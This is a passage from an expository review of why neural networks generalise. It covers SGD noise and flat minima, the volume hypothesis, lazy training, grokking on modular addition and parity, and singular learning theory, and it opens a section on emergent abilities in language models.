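The second term comes from entropy, because a flatter minimum contains more low-loss configurations. If two minima have equal loss but one is four times as sharply curved in ten directions, the flatter one is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. Flat minima might also generalise better, since their rules still work when the weights change slightly.

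Unlike thermal noise, the noise in real training tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss is most sharply curved. In a single direction with curvature h and noise of strength D, the weight fluctuates with variance D/h, which raises the average loss by D/2. Thermal noise has the same D in every direction, so it raises the loss equally in sharp and flat directions. If D is proportional to h, noise in a direction with 100 times the curvature raises the loss 100 times as much. SGD therefore leaves sharp minima more readily than it would if its noise were thermal.

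The noise in SGD also varies across the loss landscape. Together, these effects can produce a non-equilibrium steady state, in which the weights keep circulating after the loss has levelled off. With thermal noise, the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. Huang and Deng report a calculation in which the crossing time for SGD depends instead on the logarithm of the loss and follows a power law in the learning rate. Researchers still disagree about whether SGD noise also includes occasional very large jumps.

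Training may not reach a steady state. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training and end it after a fixed time, so the weights may stop moving before they have covered much of the landscape. Some kinds of noise in the labels can also reverse the bias towards flat regions.

### Testing the comparison with a gas

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues tested how far thermodynamics applies to SGD in a steady state (*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, 2025). They used networks whose output depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length r. Many practical networks come close to this because they contain layers that rescale their signals.

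In such a network the slope is always at right angles to the weight vector, so every step makes the vector slightly longer. Weight decay, of strength λ, shortens it again. The two balance when

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1) / (2λ),

where d is the number of weights and σ² measures the noise. Raising the learning rate 16-fold should double the length, and raising the weight decay 16-fold should halve it. If r²/2 is the volume, λ the pressure and

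T = √(ησ²λ / (2(d − 1)))

the temperature, this becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2. Stronger weight decay compresses the weights as pressure compresses a gas.

The theory also predicts how the entropy S of the steady state responds to the two settings:

∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2.

To check this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a narrow version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 43,692 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of settings. They estimated the entropy from 1,000 snapshots of the weights, taken 25 steps apart, and smoothed the results. The two sides of the equation agreed to within about 3%. The measured lengths also matched the theory except at large learning rates and strong weight decay, where individual steps were too big for the approximation to hold.

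This agreement confirms how the weight vector's length behaves and that η and λ affect its direction through their product, but not that the directions follow a Boltzmann distribution in the loss. The total entropy is the entropy of the direction plus (d − 1) ln r, where r is the length. Since r is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), the second term alone produces the predicted (d − 1)/2. The first term cancels whenever the spread of directions depends only on ηλ.

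In fact they should not, because the noise in a real network differs between directions. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with another energy function. Nobody has a general formula for it, so they could not check directly whether training minimises the free energy. The noise strength σ² also varied with the settings, although the theory treats it as constant. Finally, they chose a narrow network partly to avoid overparameterisation, because a network that fits every image can settle at a minimum where the noise dies away. But the puzzle about generalisation arises for networks that do fit every image.

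### The same rule can be flat or sharp

Flatness is also problematic because it can differ between networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, the curvature across the line of solutions is a² + b². It is 2 at a = b = 1, but 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks multiply their input by exactly 1. Similarly, in common classifiers, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged but can make the minimum much sharper.

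A simple measure of curvature therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises. Despite these counterexamples, the tendency of flat minima to generalise better seems fairly robust, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). This may be because ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided weights. Counting the good solutions nearby, as local entropy does for the perceptron, gives a broader measure than the curvature at one point. However, the distances between solutions also depend on how the weights are scaled.

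### Simple rules take up more of parameter space

A second explanation, called the volume hypothesis, does not depend on the details of SGD. Rules that generalise may occupy far more of parameter space than rules that memorise, in which case almost any method of reaching low loss would find them. The same argument explains why common RNA shapes evolve.

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the rule that the network computes. It can be worked out in full for a single neuron with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. There are 16 possible rules for the four pairs of inputs. If the three parameters are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the share of parameter space that belongs to each rule can be calculated with geometry.

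| Type of rule | Number of rules | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or depends on one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| One pair of inputs gets a different answer from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the inputs agree | 2 | 0 |

The simplest rules are the most common even in this three-parameter network. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) credits Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) with early evidence that larger networks with random parameters also compute some functions far more often than others. Chris Mingard and colleagues, in work that includes a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, then analysed SGD as though it sampled from this uneven distribution and kept only functions that fit the training data.

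Madhow and Wang proved a version of the argument for an imaginary learner that picks at random among all parameters that fit the training data. Suppose that a small network with w units in each layer already computes the correct rule. We can place it inside a larger network with W units in each of D layers by letting w units per layer do the work and keeping their connections from the other units weak. This restricts about wWD weights and leaves the rest almost free. If each restricted weight must fall within a fraction 1/q of its range, a random draw satisfies all the restrictions with probability

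q^(−wWD).

A network that is wrong about a fraction ε of new images, on the other hand, fits n training images by luck with a probability of about e^(−εn). Bad networks are therefore outweighed by good ones once εn exceeds wWD ln q. The typical error of a random solution should be no more than about

ε ≈ wWD ln q / n.

In the general theorem, ln q can grow in proportion to the depth of the small network.

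With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wWD is 100,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. So the number of images needed depends much less on the large network's size than its weight count would suggest. This also explains the experiment with random labels. True labels may follow a rule that a small network can compute, but a network has to store random labels one by one, so no small network fits them and the result gives no guarantee for them.

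The guarantee is still weak for practical networks. In this example, the guaranteed maximum error is above 100% for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, even if we leave out ln q. Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong, but if a fixed share are wrong, the guaranteed maximum error is roughly that share multiplied by W. With 1,000 units per layer and one wrong label in 100, it is again above 100%.

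Some experimental evidence also comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). When researchers added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the minima they found had much smaller volumes than those for the original data. Differences in volume can be enormous when there are many weights. If one region is 10% narrower than another in each of 10,000 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10⁴⁵⁸.

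If SGD had thermal noise and ran until it reached equilibrium, it would visit regions of equal loss in proportion to their volume, so the noise and volume explanations would predict the same networks. The explanations differ because SGD's noise is not thermal and training is too short to reach equilibrium.

### The path can decide as well

Even without noise, where gradient descent starts and how it moves can determine which solution it reaches. Consider a model with two weights that must satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 10. Many pairs work, including (3, 1) and (0, 10). If both weights start at zero, every step changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, so gradient descent always ends at (3, 1). For a new input that involves only w₁, this solution predicts 3, whereas (0, 10) predicts 0. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that SGD started from zero always finds the solution with the smallest weights in such linear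 models.

This helps explain double descent in large networks. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data, and then falls again. At the peak, a linear model has only one exact fit, which may need huge weights to accommodate noise in the data. With more parameters there are many exact fits, and gradient descent reaches one with small weights. Huang and Deng report that theorists have worked this out exactly for several simple models, but not for deep networks in general.

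The learning rate η, which sets the step size, also limits how sharp a minimum the weights can settle in. In a direction with curvature h, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights move away from the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.01, this happens at curvatures above 200. When every step uses all the training images, which removes the noise, the curvature typically rises to this limit and then hovers around it. SGD usually stabilises at a lower curvature, so noise leads to flatter minima than the step size would alone.

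The solution that training finds also depends on the starting weights, whereas a random draw from the set of solutions would not. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in the two-weight network. Starting from a = b = 0.1, it ends at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, it ends near (3.02, 0.33), where the curvature is about 9.2.

### Guessing instead of training

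*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the path SGD takes matters by finding solutions without SGD. Its "guess and check" method draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training images, and repeats with new weights until a network gets every image right. The chance of finding a given kind of solution therefore depends only on the volume it occupies in weight space. If SGD finds general rules only because of its path, the guessed networks should do worse on new images.

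Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and kept its weights between −1 and 1. It had to distinguish two classes from 2 to 32 training images. Networks with guessed weights were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD. This is strong evidence that gradients aren't necessary for generalisation on tasks of this size.

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If a random network labelled each image by coin toss, it would get 16 images right once in 65,536 attempts, 32 images once in 4.3 billion, and 100 images once in about 10³⁰. Random networks do somewhat better than this because they tend to treat similar images alike, but not well enough to train a practical classifier this way.

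For ten classes and up to 1,000 training images, Chiang and colleagues therefore turned to methods such as pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. These methods calculate no gradients, but they are a poorer test of the volume hypothesis because, as Whitelam and colleagues showed, random changes followed by selection move downhill on average, much as gradient descent does. Pattern search also follows a path from a starting point, so any agreement with SGD could come from similar paths as well as from volume.

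Later results were more mixed. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compared random networks that fit a small training set with networks trained by SGD. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but this improvement came from SGD rather than the architecture. As depth increased, random and trained networks behaved similarly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved, for a simplified model, that guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits the training data, generalises worse as width increases and does worse than gradient descent. Guess and check did better with greater depth.

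The finding about width is a serious problem for the volume hypothesis, because very wide networks generalise well in practice. It is compatible with Madhow and Wang's theorem, in which the upper limit on the error rises with W, although a rising limit does not prove that the actual error rises. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the experiments so far as seemingly contradictory. Guessing until the training error reached zero gave poor generalisation in one set of experiments, while sampling with methods from molecular dynamics suggested the opposite.

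Simple rules occupy a larger volume of parameter space, which probably accounts for much of the preference for them. The path SGD takes probably adds to that preference, especially in wide networks. How much each contributes in a classifier of practical size is unknown, because no one can sample its solutions by guessing parameters at random.

### Networks so wide that their features barely change

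Theorists can calculate the whole path of training for one kind of network, an extremely wide one. Suppose that the output is the sum of N hidden units, each multiplied by 1/√N. If every unit changes by about 1/√N in a helpful direction, the output changes by

N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1.

With 10,000 units, each unit's weights need to change by only about 0.01 to change the output by 1. As the number of units N grows, the individual changes become so small that the output is approximately a linear function of the weights throughout training.

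In this limit, a fixed table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel shows how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. With a squared-error loss, the errors on the training images split into independent patterns. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−κt), where t is training time and κ is a constant for that pattern, which depends on the network and the images. After one unit of time, a pattern with κ = 10 has shrunk to 1/22,000 of its size, while one with κ = 0.1 has lost only about 10%. The theory also gives the network's answers for new images, so the rule that gradient descent selects can be calculated exactly.

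A feature is something that hidden units detect in the input, such as an edge or a patch of fur. In this limit, a network's features stay close to the random ones it started with, and training only changes how the network combines them. Researchers call this lazy training. It can explain how a network fits its data and even how it generalises, but not how it forms new detectors, which are the complex structure that most needs explaining.

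Multiplying each unit's output by 1/N instead of 1/√N means that each unit has to move by about 1, however many units there are, to change the network's output by 1. Huang and Deng show an example in which a network learns from a teacher with two features. With the 1/N scaling and a suitably adjusted learning rate, the network's units move far from where they started and line up with the teacher's features. Under lazy training, they stay close to their starting points.

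Physicists can follow some of these changes with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the study of spin glasses. It replaces the interactions among millions of weights with one typical unit, whose behaviour depends on random forces and its own past. The resulting equations describe how features develop, but they are exact only for infinitely large networks and are much harder to solve than those for lazy training.

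Real networks lie between these limits. Huang and Deng conclude that there is still no quantitative theory of how a network of realistic width moves from lazy training to feature learning. They expect progress to come from several connected theories, each valid under its own conditions, rather than one general theory.

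## Modular addition and parity: networks that learn an algorithm suddenly

Modular addition and sparse parity are small mathematical tasks whose correct rules are simple enough for researchers to recognise in a network's weights. Researchers can therefore write down the full rule that the network has learned, which nobody can do for an image classifier. On both tasks, a network's accuracy on new examples can stay close to guessing for most of the training and then rise abruptly to nearly 100%.

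Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Modulo 113, there are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose a network trains on 30% of them and must predict the answers to the other 8,938. There are about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ ways to fill in those answers, and only one is entirely correct.

### Perfect training accuracy, then a long wait

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on tables of this kind. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about size or order. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted that half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They called this delayed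 generalisation grokking.

The wait depends strongly on the amount of data. For a table of combined permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when they trained on 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training. On some tables, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

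### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after grokking. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, as in

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

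The network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because the error rotates the angle by 14 × 8 = 112 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

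Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how simpler two-layer networks learn the same task, from the start of training to the final model.

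### Progress that accuracy does not show

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could use two quantities to measure how much of it was present earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed. Removing them should make little difference if the network relies on memory, but should make the loss high if it relies on rotation.

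| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss and excluded loss fell |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but test loss stayed high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

The network had thus built most of the rotation algorithm before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Memorisation and rotation both fit the training data, but rotation uses smaller weights, so the sum of the loss and the weight penalty still falls as the network moves towards rotation. This slope explains the switch to rotation, although it does not show up in training or test accuracy.

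The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run.

In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a testable theory of how the two solutions compete. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the rotation algorithm needs the same weights for any number of examples. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the algorithm. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it trained further on too few examples, and that a network near the critical amount might stop at partial accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed both effects, which Varma's team named ungrokking and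 semi-grokking.

The length of the delay also depends on the size of the initial weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled this size to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which has no hidden units that could form new features, so a delay alone does not show that a network has discovered an algorithm.

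Researchers can calculate restricted and excluded loss only after a network has finished learning, because both require the network's final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Physicists have tried to derive such a jump from general principles. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two simple models of rule learning exactly and derives the distribution of waiting times before the jump. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) considers networks that also learn features.

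Their training procedure adds equally strong random noise to every weight and runs until the weights reach a Boltzmann distribution. In the first of their two tasks, a network with N hidden units learns the function

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z),

where z is the position of the input along one particular direction in a space of d dimensions and ε = −0.3. The order parameter Φ measures how far a hidden unit's weights point in that direction. Its probability has the form

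P(Φ) ∝ e^(−dS(Φ)).

With little data, S has a single minimum at Φ = 0, where a unit has no information about the direction. As data increase or noise decreases, new minima form near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 and fall to the same level as the one at zero. While they are still 0.05 higher, a unit with 150 inputs is about 1,800 times less likely to be in one of them than at zero, and a unit with 600 inputs is about 10¹³ times less likely. The change is therefore sharp only in large systems. It is a first-order transition, like the condensation of vapour, because the new minima are some distance from the old one and units jump between them.

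At first only some of the units jump. Their jumps reduce the network's error and therefore the advantage of jumping, so the other units stay at zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing a vapour, where the first droplets relieve the pressure and the rest remains vapour until the volume falls further.

The theory locates the transition by means of

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the strength of the noise and σₐ² a measure of the size of the output weights. The critical value is about 30.2. With n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σₐ² = 8/700, the formula puts the transition at σ² = 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks and found that they began to learn the cubic part at about this noise level. The change became sharper as the networks, inputs and data sets grew, as the theory predicts.

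The evidence for modular addition is weaker. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically for addition modulo 401, and the solution has a mixed phase in which the error falls by about 30%. They compared it with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, whose networks had wave-shaped weights like those the theory predicts, but did not train networks to check it. To keep the equations manageable, they added an unusual penalty on large weights and assumed that the network trains on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to test.

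A more basic difficulty is that the theory describes equilibrium. Its transition occurs when the amount of data, the noise or the width changes, but Power and colleagues held all of these fixed during training. The memorising state might persist for a while after it stops being favoured, as liquid water can below 0 °C, but the theory doesn't calculate how long that would last. Leaving that state would also mean waiting for one rare event, which fits poorly with the steady changes that Nanda and colleagues measured over thousands of epochs.

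The abrupt improvement that Barbier and colleagues calculated for deeper networks also depends on the amount of data and not on time.

### Fit against complexity

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which gives a more general account of such changes. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. After n examples, a setting's probability is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss, so n acts as an inverse temperature.

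The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight of its settings. For a region around one solution it is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n.

The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a larger λ means the volume shrinks faster as ε decreases. With n examples, the learner can hardly distinguish losses that differ by less than about 1/n. The settings that count as equally good therefore have a volume of about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ ln n.

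In the two-weight network from the previous section, with L = ½(ab − 1)², the solutions form the curve ab = 1. The strip around this curve where the loss is below ε has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If only one pair of weights were a solution, the region with a loss below ε would be an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. In general, an isolated minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, and redundant weights lower this value. Unlike the curvature, λ is the same at every solution on the curve ab = 1, so it avoids the main problem with flatness.

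The formula predicts sudden changes as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while a complex one has no excess loss and λ = 100.

| Examples n | Simple: 0.01n + 10 ln n | Complex: 100 ln n | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 921 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 608 | 1,082 | Simple |
| 104,000 | 1,155 | 1,155 | Neither |
| 200,000 | 2,122 | 1,221 | Complex |

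The two solutions are equally likely when 0.01n = 90 ln n, or n of about 104,000. Near that point, 1% more data changes the odds by a factor of about 13,000, so the learner switches almost completely from one solution to the other. The formula leaves out constant terms, which can move the crossing point.

### Why training might not follow the formula

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. A Bayesian learner weighs all settings of the weights at once, so it cannot get stuck. SGD follows a single path, and, as with image classifiers, the weights may never settle into a Boltzmann distribution. Also, the transition in the formula occurs as the number of examples grows, while in a training run it occurs with that number fixed. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes as a compromise that SGD samples from the Bayesian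 distribution but favours regions that are easier for it to reach.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for a connection between Bayesian transitions and sudden changes in training. They used a very small network that is trained to compress six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Its solutions can be drawn as polygons. The pentagon represents five of the inputs and has a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. When they sampled from the Bayesian distribution with increasing amounts of data, they observed the main transition predicted by the theory. During SGD training, the loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ rose at each step. They suggest that a Bayesian transition underlies each sudden change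 in training, but similar steps alone do not establish this.

Grokking goes in the opposite direction. The network already fits the training data, so the memorising and generalising solutions have about the same loss term, and the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested this with two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random starts, λ estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. A standard measure of curvature at first changed similarly, but it rose again after the network had generalised, while λ kept falling.

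The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived support this less clearly. For their network with 1,024 hidden units, λ is at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution. For a generalising solution that uses every unit independently, it is about 81,000. It falls below 27,000 only if the generalising solution effectively uses fewer than about 344 distinct units, which Cullen and colleagues allow for. The two formulas also count different things, because only the memorising one treats the hidden units as fixed. The measured decline is therefore better evidence than the calculation.

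Even if λ shows which solution is favoured, it doesn't show when training will reach it. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, borrowed a rule from chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on the height of an energy barrier. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The change in free energy was related to the waiting time as he had expected, but it explained little of the variation. A second test, on the polygon model, was inconclusive because the direction of the relation depended on how he identified the transitions. In both tests he measured only the difference in free energy between the two sides of the barrier, not its height, and he lists a way to estimate the height as future work.

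Estimating λ is also difficult. Lakkapragada's estimates were too low for simple polynomial models, where λ should in theory be half the number of parameters. He thinks the restricted range of inputs may have made some parameters redundant.

### How noise could lead to simpler solutions

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a mechanism that does not require Bayesian learning. Imagine two weights x and y with the loss

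L = x⁴y².

The loss is zero on both axes, so they form two valleys that cross at the origin. The loss increases as y² close to the horizontal axis, which gives λ = ½, and as x⁴ close to the vertical axis, which gives λ = ¼. Suppose the weights are in the horizontal valley and noise shakes them equally in all directions. The valley's width is proportional to 1/x², so y has more room to vary nearer the crossing. This produces an average pull of 2/x towards the crossing. After reaching it, the weights continue along the vertical valley, and they do not return when the noise is very weak compared with the slope.

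Larsson's calculations suggest that the same happens with any number of weights if the loss is smooth enough. The weights move through connected areas of zero loss towards regions with ever lower λ. He has not proved that the full process converges to this limit, and his results don't cover the uneven noise of SGD or common networks whose units have a sharp bend in their response.

The mechanism also cannot account for all grokking, because Nanda and colleagues saw it in networks trained on the entire training set at every step, with no noise from random batches. Weight decay could still move their networks towards the solution with smaller weights. Larsson notes that his equations can include weight decay, which adds a steady pull along the valley.

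### Parity: no credit for a partial answer

A network learning modular addition can memorise first and improve later, but sparse parity is hard from the beginning. The input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network is not told which k. With n = 50 and k = 6, there are about 15.9 million possible sets. As on the golf course in Levinthal's paradox, a nearly correct solution does no better than a guess: a network that has identified five of the six bits still gets only half of the answers right, because the sixth reverses the answer half of the time.

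The landscape still has a slight slope. A unit that outputs the majority of three bits disagrees with their product in six of the eight possible cases, a correlation of −0.5. A unit that outputs the majority of 51 bits has a correlation of only about −0.002 with the product of any three. It takes roughly 200,000 examples to distinguish such a weak correlation from chance, but gradients are averages over examples, so they can reflect it. If the weights on the relevant bits grow slightly faster than the others, the correlation becomes stronger and their growth speeds up. Accuracy stays near 50% until those weights are clearly larger than the rest.

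In *Hidden progress in deep learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sparse parities. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped. The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical limit for methods that learn from noisy averages. They also showed that the weights were moving towards the relevant bits before accuracy changed, so training was not a random search. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits this work with introducing progress measures, which Nanda and colleagues then applied to modular addition.

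### Adding a staircase

Parity becomes much easier if the target also includes simpler terms, for example

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first bit is correlated with f by itself, so a network can find it quickly. The second bit then becomes informative, because f tends to rise with x₂ when x₁ is +1 and to fall with it when x₁ is −1. The network can then find the third bit in the same way. For a staircase of six terms among 50 bits, a learner would have to compare at most 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 = 285 candidates, instead of 15.9 million sets of six bits. Simpler functions helped digital organisms to evolve EQU for a similar reason.

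Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a target function as the largest number of new bits that a learner has to find at once. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They showed that, for certain networks and training methods, training time grows as a power of n that depends on the leap. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 result from this work in which SGD moves from one saddle point to the next and learns increasingly complex parts of the target.

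The cubic function that Rubin and colleagues used also has a simpler, linear part, which draws the hidden units towards the right direction and so makes the cubic part easier to learn. Their networks learned it from 3,000 examples, whereas a network with fixed random features would need about half a million. Rubin and colleagues caution that they have not proved such a reduction in general.

Learning is much slower without the simpler terms, which is good evidence for the stepping-stone explanation. But adding those terms changes the task, because the network no longer has to output a parity. The experiments therefore do not show whether ordinary data contain such steps.

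### Do natural data have stairs?

Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues argue that they do, because images and sentences consist of parts that themselves have parts. In their random hierarchy model, each class produces a pair of high-level features, each of these produces a pair of lower-level features, and so on. Each feature can appear as any of m interchangeable pairs, much as a picture of a dog can show different kinds of ear.

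With eight classes, m = 8 and three levels, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs of eight symbols each. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep network needs roughly as many examples as the number of classes multiplied by m^L, where L is the number of levels, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. The network needs so few because any two pairs with the same meaning occur equally often with a given class. It can therefore group them before learning anything about the higher levels, and the groups make the next level easier to learn. A parity has no such correlations between its parts and the answer.

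The hierarchical model's rules are random and strictly layered, and those of real images are neither, so Antonio Sclocchi, Alessandro Favero and Wyart (2025) tested one of its predictions on photographs. They added noise to a picture and then restored it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Above a certain level of noise, the restored picture suddenly showed a different kind of object but still contained smaller features of the original, as the hierarchical model predicts. This result suggests that photographs have the necessary levels, but not that a classifier learns them one after another.

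## Language models: what is meant by emergence

A language model is a neural network, now usually a transformer, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Large models can add and translate, although nobody programs them to. Researchers often call these abilities emergent, but they use the word in at least four senses, and evidence for one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

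| Sense of "emergent" | Example | Must the change be sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole has a property that its parts lack | Gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not | No |
| A few variables describe a system of very many parts | Pressure and flow speed describe a liquid without tracking its molecules | No |
| Large models have an ability that small ones lack | Adding three-digit numbers | Not by definition, but the best-known cases look sudden |
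| Observers did not expect it | The abilities of ChatGPT when it appeared | No |

The physicist Philip Anderson's article "More is different" (1972) made the first sense famous. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* (Krakauer, 2023) retells his main example. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it is as symmetrical as the laws of physics. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly, and a sugar molecule practically never does. Whether a sugar molecule is left-handed or right-handed depends on its history, which the laws allow but do not determine.

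McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence* that Anderson's article never uses the word "emergence". McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and separates novelty from abruptness. Steam condenses abruptly, but a liquid differs from its gas only in degree, and one can turn into the other without a jump if temperature and pressure follow a suitable path. A glass acquires new properties gradually as it cools. Surprise is different from both novelty and abruptness because it depends on the observer, and a better forecast can remove it without changing the model.

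### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

Engineers can predict a language model's average loss quite well. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to models that have already been trained, typically of the form

L = L∞ + A/N^α.

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and A and α are constants. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training data and computation. If α is 0.08, for example, using ten times as many parameters reduces the loss above L∞ by 17%. The laws are empirical, and researchers still debate why they hold. One recent proposal is that they arise because models represent more features than they have dimensions, as the polygon networks in the previous section did.

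A single skill hardly affects this average. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.0004. If the avoidable loss is 1, making the model ten times larger lowers the average by 0.17, about 400 times as much. A scaling law can therefore hold very accurately while individual skills appear early, late, suddenly or not at all. The law also does not predict which circuits a network will use to reach a given loss.

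Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. They listed 137 examples. In one of them, modular arithmetic, models trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored near chance, and accuracy rose quickly with more training computation. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite another case from the same period, three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

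### Ten tokens, all of them right

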